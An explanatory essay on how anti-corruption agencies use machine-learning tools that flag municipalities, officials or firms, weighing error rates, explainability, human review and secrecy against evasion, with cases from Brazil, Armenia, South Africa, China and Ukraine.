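# Explainability and human oversight for AI that flags named people and firms

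## Hotspot models and tools that name a person or firm

Auditors, anti-corruption agencies, prosecutors and campaign groups use machine-learning models to search public records for signs of bribery, embezzlement, rigged tenders and fraud. The records include municipal budgets, procurement notices, company registers, reports of suspicious payments and, in many countries, officials' asset declarations. The models learn patterns from past cases and produce a score, which cannot establish that anyone broke the law. An institution then decides whether to send auditors, open a file or do nothing.

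*Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a 2025 review by the Norwegian research centre U4, sorts these tools into two main groups. Prevention models usually point to general areas of risk, which U4 calls "hotspots", while detection tools single out a particular official, company or contract. U4 argues that the stakes are much higher in detection, because a false alarm can ruin a reputation, prompt a lawsuit or lead to unjust legal action, and a miss lets serious corruption continue. Hard-to-explain models are also more common in detection, according to U4, which concludes that explainability, transparency and careful human oversight matter most at that stage. This conclusion is plausible but rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The passage cites a source for institutional resistance to opaque tools but none for the difference in stakes.

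The two labels also fit U4's own examples only loosely. Its list of prevention tools includes one that identifies politically connected firms and another that classifies individual firms as cartel members. It is therefore better to classify a tool by its output than by its label. A hotspot model scores places, sectors or types of contract for risk and names no person or firm. Named-target detection uses a model to flag an identified person or firm as suspicious. Tools that flag single tenders, such as Ukraine's Dozorro, fall between the two because anyone who opens the file can see who the buyer and bidders are.

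### A model that ranks municipalities

The best-documented hotspot model comes from Brazil. From 2003, the federal government chose municipalities by lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for about two weeks to check how the local administration had spent federal money. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021) used the audit results to train a model that uses a municipality's published accounts to estimate how likely auditors would be to find corruption there.

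The model's inputs are 797 accounting variables covering spending, revenue, assets and liabilities from 2001 to 2012. The labels it learns to predict come from audit reports. A budget year counts as corrupt if the auditors found severe irregularities such as illegal procurement, fraud, favouritism or over-invoicing, and 42% of municipalities met that test at their first audit. A looser definition that also included mismanagement that may be unintentional would have raised the figure to 76% and produced a different model.

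The model is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts cases through yes-or-no questions, such as whether property tax revenue is above a certain amount, until it reaches a prediction. Boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The finished models averaged 71 trees and about 12,000 nodes. They output a probability of corruption for every municipality in every year, including the thousands that no auditor had visited.

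On budget years kept out of training, the model was right 72% of the time, compared with 58% for always guessing "not corrupt". Its AUC was 0.78, which means it would rank a randomly chosen corrupt budget year above a randomly chosen clean one 78% of the time. Ash and colleagues then simulated using the model's scores to choose which municipalities to audit. In an average year, the lottery sent auditors to 203 municipalities and found corruption in 95. Auditing the 203 with the highest scores would have found corruption in about 168. In the final version of the study, published in 2025, Ash and colleagues still report that targeting could detect almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as random audits.

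These figures need some discounting. The main test split the data by budget year, so the model could be trained on one year of a town's accounts and tested on another. When the researchers held out whole municipalities, accuracy fell to about 63% and the AUC to 0.63, a modest improvement on guessing, according to the online appendix by Ash and colleagues. The 2021 version reports that the gains from targeting hold under this stricter split, which would require the ranking to be far more reliable at its very top than it is overall. The lottery is also a weak baseline. The researchers concede that experienced auditors would probably choose better than chance, though they had no data to test this.

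The lottery gives the model one unusual strength by removing the choice of whom to investigate. Most corruption data suffer from selective labels, meaning that they record only the wrongdoing that someone chose to investigate and managed to prove. Random audits are still limited by the auditors' work. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025), which builds a corruption index from Brazil's municipal audit reports, cautions that such an index captures only what auditors documented and may partly reflect a town's administrative capacity.

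Researchers have built similar models on other data. *What Predicts Corruption?* (Colonnelli, Gallego and Prem, 2019) also covers Brazilian municipalities, and finds that private-sector activity, financial development and human capital are strong predictors. *Gotham city. Predicting ‘corrupted’ municipalities with machine learning* (De Blasio, D'Ignazio and Letta, 2022) uses Italian police archives, and its model correctly forecast over 70% of the municipalities that had corruption crimes in 2012–2014. *Mafia, Politics and Machine Predictions* (Campedelli, Daniele and Le Moglie) reports a model that caught up to 96% of the Italian municipalities that the authorities had identified as infiltrated by mafias. Both Italian figures give the share of affected municipalities that the model caught, and don't show how many clean ones it also flagged.

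Flagging a municipality effectively identifies its mayor, since everyone in town knows who that is. Ash and colleagues found that targeting audits without adjusting for party would have sent auditors to some parties' mayors more often than to others'. They corrected for this by ranking municipalities within each party and auditing the same share of each party's municipalities, and the corruption rate among audited municipalities fell only from 86% to 84%. This matters in practice because since 2016 Brazilian officials have chosen some municipalities for audit using their own risk score.

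### What named-target tools search for

A tool can compare an official's asset declaration with earlier ones and with state registers to find wealth that the official's known income does not explain. Related tools search for conflicts of interest, such as an official's relative bidding for a public contract. China's Zero Trust programme did this on a large scale. In Brazil, MARA gives individual civil servants a corruption score based on past convictions, and Rosie, a program built by activists, checks the expense claims of members of congress for anomalies, such as claims that seem to put a member in two places at once.

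Tools for flagging firms often target bid rigging, in which supposed competitors secretly agree who will win a tender. U4 summarises a 2023 study by Huber and Imhof, who turned the bidding patterns of pairs of firms into images and trained the type of neural network used for photographs to tell cartel members from honest bidders. On Japanese and Swiss data with known cartels, it classified 19 out of 20 firms correctly on average. In a 2018 study, Wacker and colleagues looked for fake suppliers. They collected Google Street View pictures of the registered addresses of Brazilian government suppliers and trained a classifier to separate plausible business premises from arbitrary buildings and landscapes.

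A flag from these tools is not always evidence of an offence. The firm-connection model in U4's list, by Mazrekaj and colleagues, identifies over 85% of politically connected Czech firms from financial and industry data alone. But a firm counts as connected if, for instance, it donates to a party or a board member runs for office, and neither is corrupt in itself. A flag from this model is a reason to check whether the connection has brought the firm any favours, and how far it can be relied on depends on what happens next.

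### From data to sanction

Armenia's corruption prevention commission runs a system for officials' asset declarations that illustrates the order of events. Suppose a deputy minister files a declaration that leaves out a flat the property register lists as his.

The deputy minister's name is in the data from the start, as one entry among many, with no suspicion attached. The software compares his new declaration with his previous ones and with other state databases. In a learning system the result would be a score, but the Armenian commission began with a fixed list of risk indicators and planned to add a machine-learning component after a trial period. The system raises an alert, or flag, when a score passes a set threshold. U4's description suggests a low threshold, since any discrepancy that the check identifies becomes a red flag. The flag is the first thing that links the deputy minister's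 name to a suspicion. If the alert stays inside the commission, only its staff see it.

A member of staff should then check the flag before anyone acts on it. The official may have sold the flat, and the register may be out of date. In Armenia the red flag triggers a comprehensive analysis of the official's assets, so the check intrudes on his affairs even if it finds nothing wrong. If the check does not explain the discrepancy, a corruption case ordinarily moves to a formal inquiry, and banks, colleagues and relatives may then learn of the suspicion. The case may end in a sanction such as a fine, dismissal or prosecution, which the public usually hears about.

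Institutions can change who sees a flagged name and when. Rosie posts suspicions on X for the public to confirm or refute, so anyone can see a name as soon as it is flagged. The Armenian commission keeps its flagging algorithm private, citing European data protection law, so officials it flags cannot inspect the rule that singled them out.

A municipal audit model instead uses a score and a threshold to produce a list of towns. A particular person comes under suspicion only when auditors examine invoices at the town hall and see who signed them. That suspicion rests on documents the person can dispute, whereas the deputy minister first comes under suspicion because of a computer's output.

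### Errors, explanations and review

A false positive, or false flag, is a flag on someone who did nothing wrong, such as an honest supplier whose registered office looks like a private house on Street View. A false negative, or missed case, is real wrongdoing that the tool does not flag, such as a sham supplier registered at the address of a genuine office block. Ash and colleagues' counts for the Brazilian municipal model, which cover 5,299 budget years, illustrate the remaining measures.

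| What the auditors found | Model predicted "not corrupt" | Model predicted "corrupt" |
|---|---|---|
| No severe irregularity | 2,572 | 486 (false positives) |
| Severe irregularity | 993 (false negatives) | 1,248 |

The base rate is the share of the whole screened population that has in fact done wrong, here 2,241 of 5,299, or 42%. Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be right:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags = 1,248 ÷ (1,248 + 486) = 72%

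More than a quarter of the model's flags were wrong, and it missed 44% of the corrupt budget years. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the simulated audit policy, which selects only the municipalities with the highest scores, precision rises to 86%, but a year's audits reach only about 7% of the corrupt municipalities. Precision also falls when the base rate falls, even if the model stays the same, so the 72% precision cannot be assumed to hold for tools that screen officials or companies.

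Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a system gave a particular output. Zinnbauer (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in anti-corruption*, lists its absence among the weaknesses of AI in this field. Either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation can provide it. An interpretable model is simple enough that its own workings can serve as the explanation. For example, an official could follow the branches of a single small classification tree for Italian municipalities from the first question to the forecast. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after an opaque model has produced its output. Ash and colleagues, who call their own model a black box, explained it this way by ranking the budget items by how often the trees split on them. Farm spending and a tax on rural land ranked near the top.

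That ranking would do little to explain to a mayor why his town was on the list. It covers the model as a whole and does not show whether more spending on an item such as farming raises or lowers the risk. For most items, it can do either, depending on the rest of the budget. The researchers also tried linear models, which would have been easier to understand, but they did no better than guessing on the same data.

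Experts disagree on which models count as interpretable. U4 counts random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, as relatively interpretable because a user can see which variables contributed most to a prediction. Ash and colleagues class all such combinations of trees as black boxes. Their view fits the definition above better, since nobody can read hundreds of trees as an explanation. U4 also concedes in a footnote that explanations from these models are limited and sensitive to small changes in the data.

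Human review is a person's check of one flag before anyone acts on it, as when someone telephones the property registry about the Armenian official. Human oversight is broader and covers all the arrangements by which people supervise a system, including the power to overrule or stop it. A commission that suspends its tool after a run of false flags is exercising oversight, even if no single reviewer has erred. Zinnbauer regards a human who makes the final decision as a precondition for just and accurate outcomes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can undermine this safeguard. A reviewer who approves every flag on an expense claim follows the procedure but does not protect people from false flags.

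### Where the disagreement lies

U4's reasoning supports stricter safeguards for tools that name a person or firm than for tools that identify a place, with a fuller explanation of each flag and a more demanding review. A rival position is to treat the flag as a lead for investigators, much like an anonymous tip, and rely on the protections that already apply to inquiries and sanctions. Others think that extra review cannot make up for an opaque score, and would allow only interpretable models for scoring people, or no scoring of people at all.

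The comparison with a tip looks weak if most flags on named targets are wrong, or if a false flag does its damage before any inquiry begins. If missed cases hurt the public far more than false flags hurt the people named, strict safeguards may do more harm than good. The case for more explanation and review depends on whether either one catches false flags. The claim that opacity makes institutions resist these tools depends on what officials objected to when they resisted.

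## The case for stricter safeguards when the output is a name

U4 argues for stricter safeguards in a few sentences, but the wider literature supports a fuller case. *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption* (Köbis, Starke and Rahwan, 2022) describes what a wrong accusation does to the accused. The public integrity chapter of the OECD's 2025 report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* sets out duties for agencies that use AI in sensitive decisions. These works provide four arguments, which don't all support the same safeguard.

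### Who pays for a wrong flag

A wrong flag on a named supplier puts most of the burden on one firm, which may have to produce records, hire a lawyer and wait for a contract, while everyone else benefits from the screening. The burden is spread more widely when a town is audited unnecessarily. When Brazil's audit lottery sent a team to an honestly run town, taxpayers across the country shared the cost of the auditors' time, and the clean audit still provided useful information. A model that ranks towns wastes audits in the same way when it is wrong.

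An agency that sets its threshold by weighing total harms against total benefits across thousands of cases may accept some wrong flags, but gains in other cases do not make up for a wrongly flagged supplier's loss. This is a reason for a person to check each flag before the agency acts on it. It supports explanation only indirectly, because a reviewer needs to see what produced a flag in order to test it.

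However, a loss that falls on one person or firm justifies stricter safeguards only if it is also heavy. A parking fine falls on one person, but few people would want a second official to check every ticket. The argument also leaves out missed cases, which U4 counts among the grave consequences of errors in detection. A missed case harms the public whether the tool ranks towns or names suppliers. Extra checks can even add to the missed cases, if reviewers wrongly dismiss correct flags or never get to them.

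### Damage before any finding

Köbis and colleagues argue that an accusation of corruption carries a particularly strong stigma. Once it is public, they say, people tend to judge the accused long before a court does, and the loss of reputation is irreversible. If they are right, nothing later in the case can repair the harm. An inquiry may clear a deputy minister who left a flat out of his asset declaration, but his neighbours will already have heard that he was suspected.

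The claim is plausible, but the article offers little evidence for it. For the stigma, the accepted manuscript cites a study that validates a word list for measuring the tone of German political language. That study does not measure what happens to people after an accusation. The sentence about irreversible loss has no reference. Wrongly flagged people have suffered serious harm in some documented cases, but those cases do not show how often a suspicion does lasting damage.

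Rosie, a program that posts automatically about Brazilian legislators' expense claims, leaves no time for a check before publication. U4 reports that Rosie has identified 8,276 suspicious transactions involving 735 members of congress. U4 also warns that false positives can harm reputations if agencies publish scores or alerts without human verification.

This argument supports human review, as long as the review happens before the flag leaves the office that produced it. It gives little support to explanation, because publishing the reasons for a false flag also spreads the suspicion. Confidentiality would protect people more directly, but U4 lists only explainability, transparency and human oversight. An agency can manage any conflict with transparency by publishing how its model works, how many flags it raises and how many turn out to be wrong, while keeping the flagged names confidential.

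### Grounds that a person can answer

U4 cites integrity frameworks that require agencies to help people affected by an AI decision understand the outcome, and to let them challenge it. The OECD also wants experts and lay people to be able to understand the reasoning behind decisions, with mechanisms for recourse and challenge. An effective challenge depends on an explanation, because someone who does not know the grounds for a suspicion can only deny it in general terms.

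If the Armenian commission told the deputy minister only that his declaration had scored 0.91 for risk, he would have no way to respond, but if it told him that the property register lists a flat missing from his declaration, he could send in the contract of sale.

U4 distinguishes between understanding how a system works in general and understanding how it reached an individual outcome, a distinction it takes from earlier work by Kossow and colleagues. A general explanation is often enough for a ranking of towns. A council can use it to ask whether the model treats rural towns fairly, or whether it sends auditors to one party's mayors more often than to another's. A named person also needs an explanation of how the system reached its result in their own case.

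This argument supports explanation more strongly than the other three do, but it calls for an explanation of the suspicion, which may differ from an explanation of the model. An investigator who starts with an opaque score and then discovers the missing flat can give the deputy minister something specific to answer. An interpretable model could give a full and accurate list of the factors behind his score, such as his ministry, rank and years in office, and still leave him with nothing to rebut. The argument also supports human review, because an answer is useless unless somebody with the authority to withdraw the flag reads it.

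An official who learns of a flag immediately may move assets or agree on a story with others. U4 also points out that officials who know what triggers a flag could sell that information to people who want to avoid one. For similar reasons, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, accepts that agencies may restrict some details to qualified and authorised people, in principles that U4 reproduces. An agency's duty to give grounds is therefore strongest when it is about to act against someone, and weaker when the software raises the flag.

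### Evidence about this person's acts

Suppose a model gives 100 suppliers the same high score and 90 of them are shams. Each supplier has a 90% chance of being a sham, but nothing in the score separates the ten honest firms from the rest. A court that fined all 100 on the score alone would punish those ten without looking at anything they did. Legal philosophers call this the problem of bare statistical evidence. On one view, a sanction requires evidence that the particular firm broke the rules, and resemblance to firms that did is not enough, however high the probability.

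The problem is worse when the past cases are unrepresentative, as the convictions behind MARA's scores for Brazilian civil servants may be. Köbis and colleagues note that political agendas can drive investigations and convictions, so such data are often biased. U4 reports a related criticism that selective labels skew MARA towards staff of agencies with strong internal oversight. Two civil servants who behave identically could get different scores because one's agency looks harder for wrongdoing.

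Some tools name their targets by comparing records rather than by resemblance. The Armenian check identifies a specific flat missing from a specific declaration, and Rosie can detect that a legislator's claims put him in two places at once. Flags like these point to something the person apparently did and can serve as a first piece of evidence. The neural network that classifies firms as cartel members falls in between, because it uses the firms' own bids but classifies them by their similarity to bids from known cartels. The argument therefore applies most strongly to learned scores such as MARA's, and hardly at all to simple comparisons of records.

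Where the argument does apply, it supports a demanding form of human review, in which the reviewer looks for new evidence, for example by visiting a supplier's registered address and finding an empty lot. Approving a score because it looks plausible adds no evidence. The OECD similarly says that AI-generated evidence needs an audit trail showing how the agency obtained and assessed it. An explanation of the flag is less useful. It can show that the flag rests on resemblance alone, but it cannot supply the missing proof. The argument concerns sanctions, and does not rule out using a score to decide whose file to open first.

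### Reviewers inside a corrupt institution

All four arguments depend on the reviewer being honest. Köbis and colleagues describe a "corruption trap", in which the people responsible for fighting corruption are corrupt themselves. Police officers drop investigations for bribes, and prosecutors choose cases to suit a political agenda. They see great potential for AI in such places because, without a human in the loop, nobody can tamper with the process. They also acknowledge that this idea is in tension with the ethical principle that people should stay in control.

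This is a serious problem for the case for human review, since a reviewer who can dismiss false flags can also dismiss a correct one to protect a friend. Removing the reviewer would not solve it, because somebody still chooses the training data, sets the threshold and decides whom to prosecute. Köbis and colleagues warn that governments may use these tools against their opponents, especially where the rule of law is weak, and a list of names is more useful for that purpose than a list of towns. It would be better to make reviewers record their reasons for dismissing flags as well as for pursuing them, and to have an outside body check a sample of both.

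### When a place points to a person

The most damaging objection is that the distinction between flagging places and flagging people often doesn't hold. The Brazilian model's flags on towns already pointed to their mayors, and U4's own list of prevention tools includes an even clearer case, a 2022 model by Gallego and colleagues that predicts corruption in Colombian municipalities. Its output is a municipality, but it was trained on disciplinary prosecutions, and U4 describes the outcome it predicts as misconduct by mayors.

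A more recent example comes from South Africa, where the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African research organisation, has built an Anti-Corruption Tracker that assesses public institutions for signs of state capture, the takeover of public bodies for private gain. According to an article by the ISS team on allAfrica, an AI tool scans court records, audit reports, parliamentary proceedings and investigative journalism for recurring entities, relationships and behaviours. Analysts then assess the credibility, context and relevance of the evidence against defined criteria, and only they can raise a flag. The nine possible flags include improper appointments, corrupt awards, financial malpractice and obstructing accountability.

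In July 2026 the team assessed ten institutions in the water sector. It found signs of improper senior appointments in six, irregular contract awards in seven and financial malpractice in nine. Although these are formally findings about institutions, a flag for improper senior appointments also reflects on the people who hold those posts, and anyone can look up who they are.

The results for local government come even closer to naming people. The team's article *South Africa: Between Ballots*, published by allAfrica just before the 2026 municipal elections, covers 20 municipalities. The team found systemic financial malpractice in 17 of them, and improper appointments that had often enabled corruption in 14. Corrupt networks in the smaller municipalities tended to centre on one or two officials. The article names no officials, but it refers to several by office and municipality, including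 two former mayors, a finance chief and a deputy mayor. A reader could identify most of them with a single search.

The tracker's analysts already review the evidence before they raise a flag, which is one of the safeguards U4 wants for tools that name people. The ISS evidently thinks a flag on an institution needs this much care. However, neither article describes a chance for an institution or its officials to respond before publication. About 50 reports are free to read online, and the team hopes to cover around 200 institutions by the end of 2027. It expects the reports to inform audit plans, parliamentary questions and requests for formal investigations, all of which can lead to particular people. The findings are the team's own, and neither article gives an error rate.

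In predictive policing, where police forces use data to forecast crime, a place label can harm people without identifying anyone. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism*, a campaign based on a February 2025 report, quotes a youth worker on Graham Park, a London housing estate. She describes police putting children as young as 15 on the ground in handcuffs and says that the estate's "crime hotspot" label serves to justify the force. At least 33 UK police forces have used predictive tools, including 32 that have used geographic prediction, according to the press release *Almost three-quarters of police forces attempt to predict crime*.

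The quotation is one person's account, published by an organisation campaigning for a ban, and it cannot show how police would have behaved without the label. The mechanism is still easy to understand. A mayor is exposed because the town has only one, whereas young people on a large estate are exposed because officers cannot tell which of them, if any, the prediction concerns. Amnesty International UK therefore says that the tools treat whole communities as potential criminals. Until the government prohibits them, it wants people and communities to have a right to know about the systems and meaningful ways to challenge policing decisions that rely on them. It applies these demands to predictions about places as well as individuals, which U4's distinction would not suggest.

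### Identifiability and the next step

A defender of stricter safeguards can accept all of this and still argue for a different test, in which the level of protection depends on how easily someone can connect the output to a particular person and on what happens to people as a result. The level of protection would then be the same whether an agency called its tool prevention or detection.

Whether a flag identifies someone depends partly on how many people or firms it covers. A flag on an office identifies its director if there is only one, while a flag on a sector with 3,000 firms identifies nobody. For a similar reason, statistical offices already withhold table cells that describe only a few people. Identifiability also depends on who sees the output, since a colleague can often recognize someone from a description that the public could not.

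What officials do with the output matters just as much, and it can change while the output stays the same. Under Brazil's lottery, an audit was no sign that a mayor was corrupt, because any eligible town could be drawn. Once officials choose towns by risk score, people may reasonably take an audit as a sign that the mayor looks corrupt. Continuing to pick some towns at random would partly protect the reputations of honest mayors whose towns score high. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions already combines AI screening of benefit claims with random audits, although the OECD's *Anti-corruption & public integrity* page presents those audits as a protection against automation bias.

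The table applies the revised test to five tools. The only one not introduced earlier is a set of dashboards from the United Nations Development Programme that compares corruption risks in public procurement across countries.

| Tool | Who could identify a person from a flag | What happens next | Safeguards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDP country dashboards | Nobody | Further research | A warning to readers, and verification |
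| Brazilian municipal risk score | Anyone in the town | Auditors inspect the records | Confidential scores, some random audits and tests for political bias |
| ISS tracker | Anyone who looks up the office-holder | A public report, then possibly an investigation | Review and a chance to respond before publication |
| Armenian declaration check | Commission staff | A full analysis of the official's assets | Review before the analysis, and grounds before any formal step |
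| Rosie | Anyone on X | Immediate publicity | Review before posting |

Even the dashboards need some checking. UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) warns that high risk values may reflect the structure of a market rather than corruption, so users must verify them through further research. Some human review is therefore appropriate for every tool, and the disagreement is about how much more is needed when a tool names a person or firm.

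The result for Rosie is open to challenge. Köbis and colleagues are more optimistic about tools that citizens use to watch the government than about tools that governments use themselves, and Rosie invites the public to do the reviewing. Legislators also spend public money and, unlike a small supplier that the software wrongly marks as a sham, can easily make their replies heard. These differences may justify a quicker check for legislators' expenses, but a false accusation is still harmful when it comes from a volunteer's program.

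The revised test keeps the core of U4's claim. A tool that outputs a name makes identification certain, so it will usually need more protection than one that ranks sectors or regions. The requirement for evidence about a person's own acts is also unchanged, because it applies to any sanction, whatever led investigators to the case. The revision drops the assumption that hotspot models are safe because they name no one, and it relaxes the rule for some named flags. If a flag on a firm leads only to a clerk comparing two registers, and nobody outside the office learns of it, a short note of the reason and a quick check may be enough.

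A rule based on identifiability and likely consequences is harder to enforce than one based on names. Anyone can see whether a tool outputs names, but judging identifiability and consequences takes knowledge of the institution, and the answer changes if a list leaks. An agency that wants to avoid the stricter duties also has an incentive to play down the consequences of its flags. A sensible compromise would be to apply the stricter duties by default whenever a tool outputs a name, and to require the agency to justify lighter duties for a particular use. Tools that flag places or institutions would need an assessment of whom the flags expose before anyone uses them.

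## The case for treating a flag as an investigator's lead

Investigators, tax authorities and audit bodies have good reason to resist stricter duties for every tool that outputs a name. Much of their work has always begun with information that nobody can fully explain, such as an anonymous letter about an official's new villa or a losing bidder's phone call about a rigged tender. The agency checks the land register and bank records without sending the official a copy of the letter, and closes the file if the records show nothing unusual. If they show a bribe, prosecutors build their case on the records rather than the letter.

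On this view, a flag is a tip like any other. The accused must be able to see and contest the evidence, but investigators gather that evidence independently, so it doesn't matter at trial whether the first suspicion came from a neighbour, a business rival or a neural network. Requiring a full explanation of the flag would hold software to a higher standard than an anonymous letter, whose writer may have a grudge. Tax authorities already keep their rules for selecting audits confidential, and some laws make exceptions for fraud detection.

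Without such leads, many cases would never start. 凤凰网's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026), an interview on the Chinese news site Phoenix, features Wang Conghu, who studies public procurement at Renmin University of China. He recalls that regulators used to depend largely on complaints, and staff could spend three to five days just finding the files for one project. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) quotes the law professor Yang Weidong, who calls detection the core challenge because nothing else can happen until someone identifies a problem. Yang Weidong also wants clear limits on how agencies use the technology.

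### The Jiangshan lighting tender

A bribery case from Jiangshan, a small city in Zhejiang province, shows how investigators can treat a flag as a lead. China's top anti-corruption body published the case in January 2026 as an example of technology-led enforcement. The fullest account is *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜* (吕, 2026), a report for the business outlet Yicai.

Twenty-six firms bid for the first phase of a project to light Jiangshan's urban area. Years after the tender closed, the city's discipline commission, the local anti-corruption agency, ran the data through a system that links bidding documents, evaluation results and personal connections. The winner's credentials and technical capacity were unremarkable, but its evaluation score was well above the average. The system flagged the tender for possible unfair scoring by experts and possible collusion among bidders.

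At this stage, the software had found only a mismatch between two sets of figures. This did not show that Feng Jiang, who ran the financing section of the city's state asset management centre, was corrupt. The mismatch could have had an innocent cause. A firm with a thin record can still submit the best lighting design, and evaluators who recognised this would have produced the same mismatch.

Investigators therefore had to find out why the experts had scored the firm so highly, who was connected to whom, and whether anyone had been paid. They established that the winning firm's owner had used Feng to ask the person in charge of the tender for help, and had paid 500,000 yuan. Press accounts differ on where the money went. 吕 describes a payment connected with the request to the tender's organiser, while a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, says Feng took bribes from bidders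 to pay off members of review committees. The agency detained Feng in January 2025, and in November a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

The investigators used the system again to check other projects that Feng and the other suspects had worked on. According to 凤凰网, the investigation uncovered a 2020 purchase for which Feng had written the specifications around one company's product and taken more than 200,000 yuan. Unlike the first search, which started from a tender, this one started from named people, but by then the investigators had evidence against them that did not come from the software.

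The case supports comparing a flag to a tip, but it is one success that the authorities chose to publicise. Neither 吕 nor The Standard reports how many other tenders the system flagged, or how many of those flags led to no finding of wrongdoing.

### A useful lead says where to look

The Jiangshan warning also came with an explanation. It directed investigators to one winner's score and suggested what might be wrong with it. The explanation was even simpler in a case from Wugang, in Hunan province. A local model for detecting split contracts flagged the two side lanes of a main road, which the city had treated as separate projects worth about 3.25 million and 2.77 million yuan. Construction projects above 4 million yuan must go to open tender. Each contract was below that limit, but together they came to more than 6 million. Staff then found that the two projects had the same owner, location,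 type of work and source of funds, and almost the same start date.

In Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, a language model built for public tendering checks bids for signs that they share an author. People's Daily Online's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province* describes a sewer project where the model found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typing errors in two supposedly independent bids. An investigator can open both files and see the matches. The firms might still have an explanation, such as a consultant who drafted both bids without telling either client, but everyone would know which matches they had to explain.

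An investigator who received only a risk score of 0.91 for the same two firms would not know which documents to open. An anonymous letter that gave only a name and a number would be just as unhelpful. The comparison with a tip therefore supports withholding an explanation at first from the target, but not from the investigator. Wang Conghu, who insists that a lead is not evidence, also wants any system that warns of collusion to state its grounds, such as abnormal prices or shared staff and shareholders, so that regulators can verify them.

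### China's guidelines of February 2026

In February 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission and seven other agencies made it national policy to treat a flag as a lead. Their guidelines list 20 uses of AI in public tendering, according to *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding to Boost Fairness* (Zhu, 2026). Selected provinces and cities are to start using AI for tasks such as checking documents, assisting evaluation and identifying bid rigging by the end of 2026, with wider use across the country by the end of 2027. For enforcement, the agencies want systems to look for signs of bid rigging and "provide a reference for relevant authorities enforcing discipline and laws".

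ABC Color's *China presenta una hoja de ruta para integrar la IA* (2026) reports that, under China's guidelines, an AI system's conclusions do not replace the independent judgement of the people involved or change their legal responsibilities. The guidelines also require algorithms to be registered and reviewed to reduce the risks of opacity, error and bias. Someone is therefore still expected to examine how the system works, even though the policy treats its outputs as a reference.

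The word "reference" establishes who is responsible for a decision, but not how much weight people give the output. Li Chao, a spokesperson for the commission, had earlier said the aim for bid evaluation was to move from human-dominated review to "AI-led review with human assistance". In Hefei, experts who later reviewed 657 projects unanimously adopted the model's findings in about 91% of them. This could mean that the model is reliable or that the experts defer to it. The distinction matters more in bid evaluation than in an investigation, because a committee that accepts a mistaken assessment awards the contract to another bidder, and no investigator then looks for independent evidence.

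### What a lead can set in motion

Treating a flag as a tip is harmless only if nothing happens to the target before investigators have evidence, but gathering evidence is often intrusive. Wang Conghu explains that a real inquiry into a tender involves questioning finance staff and the people who approved the project. These are the target's colleagues, and some of them will tell others. Investigators may also search an office, and an employer may suspend an official until the inquiry ends. In Wugang, three people came under formal investigation, including two described in the published account as the chairman and general manager of a state-owned company.

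A lead can also move between agencies. *China Issues New Guidelines to Accelerate AI Adoption in Bidding and Tendering* (Werner, 2026), a post for the AI auditing firm BABL AI, reports that the Chinese guidelines aim to link administrative, disciplinary and judicial oversight. Linking them could help investigators combine what different offices know, but it could also leave a mistaken warning in several databases after the office that raised it has closed the file.

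AI systems also differ from traditional tips in the number of leads they produce. Shanghai's system re-examined 12,000 old construction projects within months of starting its trial in May 2026, and Hefei's had screened more than 200,000 bid documents by June. An agency that receives a few letters a week can investigate each carefully, but it may corroborate each lead less thoroughly when it has thousands of warnings. Officials who have done nothing wrong are also changing their behaviour. Wang Conghu has noticed that some tendering bodies now hesitate to hold even ordinary meetings with companies.

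The evidence may also be less independent than the comparison assumes. 吕 warns that investigators who take an algorithm's alert as fact may prejudge the case. The risk is small when they are checking whether someone transferred 500,000 yuan, because bank records can settle the question. It is larger when they must decide whether an evaluator's generous score was honest, because an investigator who already suspects a bribe will tend to read the score as a sign of one.

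Treating a flag as a lead limits what an agency may do with the flag alone, but it does not require the agency to notify people the moment it flags them. Checking a register that staff may already consult needs little justification. A search or a suspension needs more than a flag, and a judge who would refuse a warrant based on an anonymous letter should also refuse one based on a score.

### Secrecy as a defence against evasion

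Even if flags were nothing like tips, investigators would have another reason to keep their methods private, because people who know what triggers a flag can avoid triggering it. Ukraine, which runs public tenders through an open online platform called Prozorro, tried two approaches to this problem within days of each other.

On 30 October 2018, the State Audit Service began checking tenders automatically against 35 risk indicators, including missing digital signatures, missed deadlines, missing documents and a large number of lots in one tender. Two days later, the anti-corruption group Transparency International Ukraine presented a test version of an AI system for Dozorro, its procurement monitoring network. The group's *DOZORRO artificial intelligence to find violations in ProZorro* (2018) explains that the developers avoided a fixed list of indicators by sending about 3,500 tenders to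 20 experts and asking only whether each tender carried any risks. They hid the amounts and the buyers' names to keep the answers objective.

The algorithm learned from these answers to estimate the risk in new tenders, and sent the suspicious ones to civil society groups. The system reinforced the suspicions that the groups confirmed and discarded those that were wrong. This training does not depend on past convictions, so it avoids one source of selective labels, but it reproduces whatever the 20 experts overlooked. The feedback also leaves out rigged tenders that nobody checks, so the system cannot learn from them.

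Volodymyr Flionts, the developer, argued that corrupt officials adapt easily to clear criteria, whereas his system had no "definite coefficients and formulas" for them to exploit. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because a trained model still applies a learned rule. His stronger point is that the rule is hard for outsiders to state and changes as experts notice new tricks. In the test, the system helped identify 26% more tenders with an unjustified choice of winner, 37% more with groundless disqualifications and 298% more with collusion. Transparency International Ukraine gives no underlying counts, and the results do not show whether secrecy contributed to the gains.

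Open Contracting Partnership's *How to make better public procurement decisions with business intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 30,000 people now rely on Prozorro's analytical tools. Anyone can also use the open data behind those tools to learn what monitors can see.

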